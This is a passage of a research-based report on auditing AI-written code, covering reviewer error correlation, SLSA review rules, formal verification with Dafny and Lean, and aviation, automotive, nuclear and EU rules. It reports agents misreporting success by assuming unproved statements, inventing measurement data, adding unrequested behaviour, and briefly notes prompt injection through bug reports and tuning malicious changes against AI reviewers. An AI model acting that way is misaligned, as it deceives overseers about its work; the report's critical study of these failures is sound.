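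*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt or the language made little difference. The programs' failures overlapped even more on boundary values, such as the valve's 6.0 bar. Groups from a single model were still more reliable overall, at 0.94, presumably because the better models supplied more of them. A company choosing models should therefore consider their reliability as well as how much they differ.

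### Whether another developer's model helps

Models from different developers share many errors outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

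A majority vote among models can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. These results may overstate the problem for code review, because a multiple-choice question can present every model with the same plausible wrong answer.

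In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a study closer to code review, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same Claude model in new sessions found 43% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could have been chance. The mixed pair may therefore have found more than the two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the models came from different developers. Song used an unaudited automatic matcher to determine which errors had been found.

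Song's data suggest that starting a new session improves review only slightly by itself. On a combined measure of errors found and false alarms, Claude scored 28.6 when it reviewed in a new session and 27.1 in the conversation that had produced the work. This difference could be due to chance.

Which model reviews which can matter more than whether the models come from different developers. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. A reviewer then read each program without running it and submitted a final version.

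| Author | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When reviewing Claude's programs, Codex broke 13 that worked and repaired three that were faulty. A reviewer that could only accept or reject programs would not have broken the working ones. Codex also improved its own programs by 13 percentage points when it reviewed them, so a model can find some of its own mistakes. On these tasks, the reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than whether it came from a different company than the model that wrote the code.

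Switching to a different model does not supply a missing requirement. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One program called for aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how hidden the convention was and on the reviewer's model family. The `>` in the valve code is the same kind of fault, so the water company would probably gain more from giving its reviewer the original requirement than from buying a second model.

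### What human reviewers notice

Controlled studies have produced better measurements of how people read AI-written code than of how many faults they find in it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool, so only the label differed. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no change in thoroughness. The researchers had planted faults but did not count how many the participants found, so the extra time is not evidence of better detection.

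The labels also displayed a prompt, and 14 of the 32 participants used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. Using it as a requirement could do harm in the valve example, because a reviewer who checks the code against the prompt's "above 6 bar" will conclude that `>` is correct.

In the 2026 study *Coding with "enemy"*, most developers missed deliberate sabotage. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes an experiment in which 917 students received AI-written code, some of it with small bugs added. The students completed nearly 90% of their sessions successfully, but a session could succeed through testing and repeated attempts, so the figure doesn't show how often students noticed a bug by reading the code.

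Reviewers may also be too confident. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues, who found that developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary. Khojah's participants seem more careful, but they knew that an eye tracker was recording them.

Reviewers also have more to read. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% longer reviewing each pull request. It also cites a project in which one developer used an agent to write as many pull requests in three days as they had submitted in the previous three years without one. *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, in which 38% of developers found AI-written code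 more demanding to review than colleagues' code.

Making reviews more formal may not improve them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) cites research from the 1990s in which more formal reviews took longer without finding more defects.

### What AI reviewers catch

Shen and colleagues evaluated current AI reviewers on 90 agent-written changes to Django, a widely used program for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were found to be wrong after stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Three Claude models reviewed every change at several effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could run code and write their own tests.

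| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Suppose 1,000 changes pass their tests and 167 of them are wrong, which is about the proportion Shen and colleagues found among Django submissions. Opus at high effort would reject about 91 of the wrong changes and 48 of the correct ones, for $120. This is a useful filter, but about 76 wrong changes would still be accepted, making up about 9% of accepted changes instead of 16.7%.

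The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 "wrong" changes, the task description may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting them may have been right. The description clearly required it for only six. Without those 32 changes, the study could no longer show that high effort beats low. The researchers used a language model to judge what the descriptions required, and they recommend that a person repeat the check.

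Running the same reviewer again may add little. Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its high-effort reviews, and it gave the same verdict every time, though with only 20 repeats the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%. If a reviewer misses the same faults each time, a second run will find almost nothing new. When a team runs fifty review rounds overnight, as the Claude Code team did on one pull request, an auditor should therefore ask what differed between the rounds.

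Opus also remembered many of the official corrections to these Django problems. It reproduced 67% of the corrections' new lines from the problem descriptions alone. It accepted 71% of the wrong changes in reviews where memory seemed to play a part, and 46% in the others. Harder problems might explain the difference. If memory is the cause, a model that writes a change and another that reviews it could both rely on the same half-remembered answer.

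AI reviewers are already common in open-source projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. The adoption rate doesn't show whether developers were rejecting bad advice or ignoring good advice. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a study in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close. The two percentages don't necessarily conflict, because "resolved" may mean only that someone dealt with the comment, not that they adopted the suggestion.

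### SLSA's two trusted persons

SLSA's fourth source level requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. It defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Any alteration made during the review needs review too, so an approval doesn't cover a correction that an agent adds afterwards. The main aim is to stop one person from changing the software alone.

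An AI reviewer therefore can't be one of the two. But an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot". This is automation that is authorised for explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and code no one can influence alone. SLSA's examples include Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the libraries a project uses.

Read literally, the definition could cover a coding agent, because it mentions the robot's code but not its instructions. A company could put the harness under two-person control and claim the exemption. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, because the prompt determines what an agent does much as code determines what an ordinary robot does. An engineer who can't alter the harness could still ask the agent to raise the valve's limit to 16 bar. An outsider might steer the agent with text hidden in a bug report, and the vendor could change the model.

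The case is stronger for an agent with a narrow job, such as updating library versions. Two people could approve a fixed prompt and model version, and the system could block the agent from changing anything except library version numbers. The limit has to be technical, because an instruction did not stop the Replit agent.

A person who prompts an agent and then approves its work counts as one party, because no other human has agreed to the change. But if the agent uploads the change from its own account, a system that compares only account names will treat the uploader and the reviewer as two parties. An auditor should check that both accounts belong to people and that the record names whoever wrote the prompt.

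The rule is harder to apply when one engineer prompts the agent and a colleague reviews the result. If the engineer counts as the uploader, two humans have taken part and the rule seems to be satisfied, even though the colleague may be the only one who has read the code. For critical software, it is safer to treat the agent as the uploader and require two human reviewers. This is practical for the water company, whose controller changes a few times a year, but not for a company that merges thousands of changes a day.

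### Letting AI reviewers replace some human review

Supporters of replacing some human review can point out that many approvals are already a formality. An engineer with forty pull requests to approve in a morning will not study each one. For about 12 cents, Opus can examine a change at any hour, run the code and reject perhaps half of the faulty changes that passed the tests. If it handled the routine changes, engineers would have more time for the ones that could hurt someone.

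The usual argument for human reviewers is that people are accountable, and at least one nuclear rule counts only human reviewers. There are also practical reasons to include them. An attacker can run the same AI reviewer privately and adjust a malicious change until the reviewer accepts it, but can't rehearse like this against a colleague. An engineer may also know things that aren't in any file, such as why the pipe's limit is 6.0 bar. *Human-AI Synergy* reports that over 95% of AI comments concern defects or improvements, while people also use reviews to understand the code and share knowledge. If only models review the controller, there may be nobody at the water company who understands it when it fails.

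AI review can reasonably replace human review where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and undo, such as in the layout of a hospital's booking page. For code that controls who can open a patient's record, AI review should for now be added to human review, preferably after it. In a field experiment, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that when the assistant stayed passive, reviewers examined all the code without relying on the AI's first hints.

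A company can measure how much a second reviewer adds by planting known faults in changes it will never release. Suppose it plants 100, and its engineers miss 40 and the AI reviewer misses 45. If the misses were independent, about 18 faults would escape both. If 30 do, the correlation between the misses is about 0.5, using the version of the formula for unequal miss rates. The AI review has then reduced the number of missed faults from 40 to 30, or by a quarter, when independent misses would have reduced it by more than half. The company should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model that writes the code or the one that reviews it, since either change can alter the correlation.

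## Machine-checked proof that code meets its specification

Two reviewers can miss the same fault, and tests cover only the inputs that someone chose. Formal verification avoids both problems for properties that engineers can state exactly. They write a specification, which states in a formal language what the code must do. They or an AI model then write a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic.

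The proof checker applies the same rules whether a professor, a language model or an attacker wrote the proof. To judge whether a proved property holds, an auditor therefore has little need for the session log or the model's name, and instead examines the specification, the checker and the proof's assumptions. The log and the model's name still matter for the parts of a program that no proof covers.

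### A proof for the valve

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its `ensures` clauses, known as postconditions, state what must be true when a piece of code finishes. This is the valve rule with one postcondition, in which the arrow means "implies":

```dafny
method MustClose(pressure: real) returns (close: bool)
  ensures pressure >= 6.0 ==> close
{
  close := pressure >= 6.0;
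}
```

The proof is short. At 6.0 bar or more, the comparison is true, so `close` is true. Below 6.0 bar, the clause requires nothing. If an agent writes `>` instead, Dafny rejects the program, even if nobody thought to test it at exactly 6.0 bar.

But Dafny would also accept `close := true`, which keeps the valve closed at every pressure and cuts off the district's water. The company wants the valve open below 6.0 bar and has not said so. The missing clause is

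```dafny
  ensures pressure < 6.0 ==> !close
```

where `!` means "not". The two clauses together allow exactly one answer at every pressure.

Even this proof covers only the sensor reading, not the actual pressure in the pipe. If the sensor sticks at 5.0 bar while the pressure climbs to 8, the code will leave the valve open, as specified, and the pipe may burst. Translating the code into C adds a case the proof does not cover, because C has a special numeric value, "not a number", that Dafny's real numbers lack. Programs often use this value for a missing reading. Comparing it with 6.0 always gives false, so the C function would leave the valve open whenever the sensor sent nothing.

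### Checking the checker

Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, checks every proof with a small core called its kernel. Isabelle, an older system, works similarly. Dafny and two comparable tools, Verus for the language Rust and SPARK for the language Ada, leave most of the work to automatic solvers, large programs that the user has to trust. The argument for trusting a proof because its checker is small therefore applies better to Lean than to Dafny.

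A small kernel can still be wrong. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a fault, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. A week earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed a less serious fault that a researcher found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have the more serious fault. But a single malicious proof could exploit that fault and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time, so a second checker gives less protection against deliberate attacks than against accidental errors.

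A proof may also rest on an extra assumption, called an axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how Lean accepted a very short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. The proof used an axiom that trusts Lean's compiler, but the compiled code for cutting out a piece of text gave a different answer from the official definition. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms showed the extra one.

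Coding agents take similar shortcuts without being malicious. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote security software in SPARK. When one agent could not prove some statements, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. A person noticed and Philipp banned this, but the agent later excluded many pieces of code from the proof. An auditor should therefore rerun the proof on a separate machine and list its axioms, its assumed statements and the code it leaves out.

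### What lay outside the seL4 and CompCert proofs

Before AI, this kind of assurance took a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program on the machine can access. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C follow their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, nearly half of them spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The researchers assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written machine-level code were correct, though later work checked the compiled program too.

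CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code prescribes. This proof reduces the need to trust the compiler. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that researchers who tested CompCert with random programs found faults in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

That post reports a similar pattern in AI-written code. Ten agents had built a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, for anything under a gigabyte. Another agent then tested it with 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

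The zlib theorem has the same weakness as the valve's first postcondition. A "compressor" that copied its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem. Evidence that the library produces zlib files has to come from elsewhere, such as the original library's tests, which the Lean version also passed.

### What AI can now prove about programs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write code from a formal specification and prove that the code meets it. Most of the specifications covered a single function, and success depended heavily on the programming language. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a proving system built around Anthropic's Fable 5 model. EasyProver solved nearly all the problems in existing tests, so the researchers created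 a harder test, AEGIS, from Rust programs translated into Lean. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing both the code and the proofs for whole projects.

| Study | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | code and proof from a specification | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| Ganguly and colleagues | VERINA: prove or refute statements about short programs | 189 of 189 |
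| Ganguly and colleagues | NTP4VC: the same, for statements from existing verification projects | 597 of 600 |
| Ganguly and colleagues | AEGIS: prove statements about translated Rust programs, 30 minutes each | 1,054 of 2,000 |
| Ye and colleagues | Vero: code and proofs for a whole project, 90 minutes each | 27 of 43 |

A prover's results in mathematics are a poor guide to its results on programs. EasyProver solved 669 of 672 university competition problems but proved only about half of the AEGIS statements. Proofs about real code must account for numbers that overflow, the ends of lists and loops that might never finish, even where none of these affects the mathematical answer.

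The Vero result came from GPT-5.5, since superseded, at its highest effort setting. It proved 87% of the individual specifications, but a project counted as solved only if all its specifications were proved. The unproved ones tended to depend on facts about the whole project that the agent never discovered. In a few projects, agents replaced a fast algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct, which was allowed because the specifications had no speed requirement. The specification for a valve controller would need a time limit for closing the valve.

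In an example from outside a benchmark, Philipp's agents wrote about 76,000 lines of encryption and networking code. For a few components, including the widely used AES encryption, the verifier proved that the code computes the right function. For most of the rest, it proved only that the code would not crash, overflow or read outside its memory.

Verified software already runs in encryption libraries, operating systems and compilers, but *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that verification is still rare in production. In one of the newest examples, Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a component of Amazon's cloud that keeps customers' virtual machines from reading or changing one another's data. The proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and they assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.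 Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Saidi doesn't credit AI with writing either.

AI-led verification has been used on at least one kind of software that controls a physical machine. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that an automated workflow produced over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs, with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. No utility or hospital appears to have reported running AI-written verified code.

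### Wrong and empty specifications

A high acceptance rate from a verifier may mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had shown that the programs would finish and were well formed, but almost nothing about whether their answers were right. This was partly because the example in the prompt had no postcondition either.

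A second system required every program to have a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. A faulty test or translation could explain some of these failures, but weak specifications are the more likely cause. For example, the specification for a program that should return the largest number in a list might require only that the result is not negative, and a program that always returns 0 would meet it.

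People write wrong specifications too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 tasks with specifications written by people, and found 80 of the specifications arguably wrong. The CLEVER team accepted every finding. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that counted as valid for 157 of the 161 tasks. The agents made most of those judgements themselves, so the figure may be too high, but it gives no reason to think that people write specifications more carefully than models do.

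Philipp's project had a fault of this kind in a more realistic setting. An agent implementing SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof passed because no specification stated the order of the two items. The mistake became apparent when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independently written implementation.

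### How to check a specification

An auditor can test a specification much as a pipeline tests code, with examples of right and wrong behaviour. The valve's first postcondition correctly allows "closed at 7.0 bar". It also allows "closed at 5.0 bar", which the company would call wrong, so the postcondition is missing a clause.

In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) asked GPT-5 for test cases that satisfied or violated each of 43 plain-English requirements for systems such as a university's course records. About 96% of the cases were valid. The researchers then tried them on thousands of wrong specifications that students had written in the Alloy language. The tests missed 38% of the wrong specifications on average with one satisfying and one violating case per requirement, and 6.4% with five of each.

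The second figure is somewhat optimistic because it leaves out requirements for which GPT-5 produced an invalid case, and because the systems were classroom exercises. GPT-5 also made a mistake that many of the students made. In each of three runs, it applied the rule "A professor cannot teach colleagues" to all professors, when the rule was meant to cover those who teach a course together. Someone who knows what the requirement means should therefore check the examples. A water engineer who can't read Dafny can still say whether the valve should be closed at 5.0 bar.

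A prover can find some errors in a specification. If one clause requires the valve to be closed at 6.0 bar or more and another requires it to be open at 6.0 or less, no program can satisfy both at exactly 6.0. While building Vero, Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs of such contradictions, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. An auditor can also plant faults in the code, as when checking tests. If the verifier accepts code that always closes the valve (`close := true`), the specification is too weak. If two people write specifications separately, a prover can look for a case where they differ, though this won't reveal a mistake that both have made.

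### Whether proof will become ordinary

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives the optimists' case in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He argues that proof was rare because it took too much work, and that AI is removing that work. Engineers would spend their time on specifications while models wrote the code and proofs. Even writing the specification can be easier than it sounds, because a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one.

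Philipp's figures give limited support to the claim about effort. One encryption component took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. Allowing for review and preparation, Philipp estimates that effort fell by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate rests on a single comparison, and the proof showed only that the component would not fail while running.

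Making proofs easier to produce helps less with programs that do several things at once. When two processes share data, the result can depend on which one reaches the data first, and a proof has to cover every possible order. Vero contains almost no such programs, because they were too hard to translate into Lean at a reasonable size, so its scores are weak evidence about them. But De Moura describes how Veil, a tool built on Lean, was used to verify a protocol that lets many computers agree on a result. The work also exposed an inconsistency in an earlier verification that two other tools had missed.

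Hardware is a firmer limit, because a proof about code can only assume that the processor and the sensor work. The water company would still want its mechanical relief valve in case either one fails.

Requirements also change. The software company Tweag (2026) describes proof maintenance as one of the biggest burdens of formal proof, since a small change to a program can require changes to many proofs. One new feature in seL4 altered less than 5% of the code, but redoing the proofs took about a person-year. Models should make such repairs much easier. They can't decide whether the changed specification is what the customer wants. People have to decide that, and they may not keep up when a service changes several times a day.

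The best candidates for proof are therefore small parts with stable requirements whose failure would have serious consequences, such as the valve rule or the check that decides who may open a patient's record. Amazon has used Lean to verify Cedar, its software for making such access decisions. A hospital could prove its access check correct and rely on tests for the rest of the booking website, but an auditor would still have to confirm that every page that shows a record calls the check first.

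## What safety standards and the law ask for

To confirm that every page calls the access check, an auditor has to know which requirement each part of the website is meant to meet. Aircraft and car engineers have recorded which code meets which requirement for decades, because their safety standards require this traceability. Those standards, like most laws, hardly mention AI-written code. They treat it the same as code written by a person, and the manufacturer remains responsible for checking it.

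### Traceability

DO-178C is the guidance that aircraft makers follow for software on board. It grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to Level E, where a failure would not affect safety. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes its emphasis on traceability, verification and effort in proportion to risk. Engineers link requirements, code and test results in both directions, as AuditCoder and TraceCoder do. For the valve, the links might look like this:

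| Requirement | Code | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close at 6.0 bar or more | `must_close` | 6.0 and 7.0 bar | pass |
| Stay open below 6.0 bar | `must_close` | 5.9 bar | pass |
| Close if the sensor sends no reading | none | none | none |
| none | `reopen_valve` | reopens after 30 seconds | pass |

The gaps are useful because they reveal that the agent overlooked the missing sensor reading and decided by itself that the valve should reopen after 30 seconds. Under DO-178C, engineers must delete code like `reopen_valve` or write a requirement for it. They must show any requirement they add to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, who can then judge whether reopening the valve is dangerous.

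ISO 26262 is the equivalent standard for cars. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous and independent the checks must be. Each software component needs its own safety requirements and test evidence.

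AI can fill in the links between requirements, code and tests without showing that the code is right. ELISA (2026), a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, says AI can be used to work out what existing code is for and write matching requirements. If a model did this for the faulty valve code, it would write the requirement "close above 6.0 bar". Every link would be in place and every test would pass, but the requirement would only repeat the mistake, so it has to come from someone who knows what the valve is for.

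### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification is the evidence a safety standard requires before engineers may rely on a tool's output without checking it. In aviation, the rules are in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a paper from an industry forum, explains that a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process in DO-178C and nobody verifies its output. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* describes five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The required level depends on the damage the tool could do.

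| What the tool could do | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the software | code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies skipping other work | proof tool that replaces some tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only miss an error | program that runs tests | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

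A coding agent belongs in the top row. If it wrote Level A software that nobody checked, it would need TQL-1. But if engineers verify its code as fully as DO-178C requires for handwritten code, the agent needs no qualification. Aircraft makers have long used unqualified compilers on the same reasoning, because they test the compiled program.

ISO 26262 leads to a similar result. Engineers ask whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error or miss one, and how likely they are to prevent or notice it. If they are highly confident that they would, the tool gets the lowest of three confidence levels and needs no qualification. The checking can be expensive, though. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that working without a qualified compiler makes certification substantially more costly.

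The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has applied this reasoning to AI. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output, but that an organisation relying on unverified output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

AI-written code can therefore be used in an aircraft or a car under the existing standards, but it requires extensive verification. Suppose writing the code takes 15% of the work on a Level A project, and requirements, reviews and tests take the rest. An agent that wrote the code instantly would save only that 15%. To save more, the company has to use AI for the checks as well, and that AI may then need to be qualified. If an agent writes the tests, someone has to review them against the requirements. An AI reviewer doesn't need to be qualified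 while people still review every change, but it does once its approval replaces theirs.

The quality of an automatic check matters too. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant for car software and an evaluation on 822 C and C++ functions, with human production code for comparison. The researchers scored the code against coding rules by simple pattern matching. They accept that production use requires established checking tools, so engineers would still have to do all the verification even if the code scored well.

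### Qualifying a model that keeps changing

Even a conventional tool is hard to qualify while its developers are still improving it. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the bounded model checker introduced earlier, lists what DO-330 would require. The developers would have to define the tool's intended behaviour and limits, plan its verification, track and resolve its faults, and ensure that engineers use only the qualified version. Each release that changes what the tool can do might have to be qualified again.

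A language model's intended behaviour is hard to define. "Turns English into correct code" is too vague to verify, and an accurate statement of the model's limits would have to cover every programming task on which it might fail. DO-330 also covers how a tool was made. The forum for aviation software, FAS, says that at the four strictest levels, tools used to develop a tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a model, those could include the programs that prepared its training data and adjusted its billions of parameters.

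ELISA notes that the output of AI models varies, which fits badly with a process built on predictable tools. Running a model in a repeatable mode would not remove its mistakes. By the 3/*n* rule, a vendor would need 30,000 error-free functions to show an error rate below one in 10,000, and would have to repeat the test for each new model.

A company can avoid much of this by qualifying a checker instead. If a proof checker is small and rarely changes, engineers could qualify it once and let successive models write the proofs.

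ELISA (2026) lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, that has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI that its publishers planned to release at the end of 2026. According to introductory slides from ELISA's June workshop, a person has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. EASA says that placing a human in the loop "is not enough", because the person also needs a workable role and suitable training.

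### Coding agents under nuclear quality rules

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of coding agents under such rules. It describes work at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, on TMAP8, a program that predicts how tritium moves through materials. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that fusion plants would use as fuel. TMAP8's developers follow NQA-1, the US nuclear industry's quality standard, although fusion software doesn't have to. The standard has around 150 software requirements, with stricter controls for software that affects safety.

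The team put its rules for agents in a file called `AGENTS.md`, stored alongside the code. Each change had to link to a written explanation of its purpose, and each commit had to record how AI was involved. The pipeline ran the full test suite. The laboratory's quality plan accepts only an independent human as the reviewer, while NQA-1 itself requires the reviewer to be someone other than the originator. Bhave and colleagues treat the person directing the agent as the author, so a second person had to review the work.

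Two validation cases, built with agents, compare the program's predictions with published experiments. In the first, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 translated a published model of tritium escaping from an irradiated ceramic but left out a term for the healing of radiation damage at high temperatures, so the program overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Human review and extensive testing found the omission, which automated checks alone had missed.

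The published paper was ambiguous on the same point, and the agent had reproduced its omission. A reviewer who only compared the code with the paper might have missed it too. The team also fitted the model's parameters automatically, which reduced its error against the measurements from 23.1% to 9.2%. Such a fit can hide a fault, because the adjusted parameters may partly make up for a missing term.

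The second case concerned hydrogen escaping from tungsten with a thin layer of oxide. OpenAI's Codex had no published model to copy, so it proposed two, and the work took about 70 commits. When the developer asked the agent to read the measurements off a graph, it ignored some data points, invented others and did not flag any uncertainty. Someone had to redo the readings by hand.

Those measurements were the test oracle. If nobody had checked them, a program that matched the invented points would have looked more accurate than a correct one. Bhave and colleagues consider validation cases a good proving ground for AI because the right answer is known, but it is known only if someone has confirmed where it came from.

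The team committed the raw session logs for the first case to the project and linked those for the second to the pull request. AI-written summaries of the logs were less useful because they abbreviated or obscured the agent's decisions. Agents also overlooked rules in `AGENTS.md` during long sessions. The researchers therefore recommend a script that automatically saves the log before every commit.

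One case took an estimated 6 hours with an agent. A comparable case had earlier taken an experienced contributor 4 to 5 days, so the work went about five to seven times faster, assuming eight-hour days. The developer who used the agent had little prior knowledge of the physical model. But the comparison was not controlled, and the two cases may have differed in difficulty. It also covers only development time, and the review work grew with the volume of code.

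The study left open whether an agent should be a configuration item, which is NQA-1's term for a component whose versions and changes the project formally controls. Bhave and colleagues see little value in controlling a model's version, since the same version can give different output, but they would record which version contributed to each commit. Their reason is not entirely convincing, because even though version control can't make a model's output repeatable, it can stop a vendor's update from replacing the model that writes safety-related code before anyone has approved the change. A project could keep using the old model until it has tried the new one on tasks with known faults and approved it.

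Keeping logs is far from universal in government. Under DOT (2026), the US transport department's AI policy, the department will keep prompts and outputs for seven days and then destroy them automatically. It keeps official records separately, according to the function they serve. After seven days, an auditor could therefore examine a session log only if someone had classed it as an official record.

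### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers far more software than the aviation or nuclear standards do, because it applies to software and devices sold in the EU that connect to a network or another device. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, manufacturers have had to report attacks and serious incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main duties start on 11 December 2027. The EU's legal database marks the act as changed, but the current consolidated version carries the original publication date, which suggests that the change corrected the text and added no new duties.

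A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. A supplier that has a model write its valve controller is therefore still the manufacturer. It must assess the security risks, take care when including third-party components, and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases. It must keep a technical file for at least ten years.

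The file must describe the product's design, development and production, and include test reports. Neither this list nor the articles on manufacturers' duties mention AI-written code, session logs or model names. A market inspector could argue that a coding agent is part of the production process, which the manufacturer must describe and validate. That reading is plausible but will have little practical effect before the main duties begin.

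The act lets manufacturers of most products assess their own compliance and declare it on their "sole responsibility". Stricter procedures apply to listed categories such as firewalls and operating systems, but the lists don't include valve controllers. The authorities can demand the technical file, so an independent check is possible but not routine.

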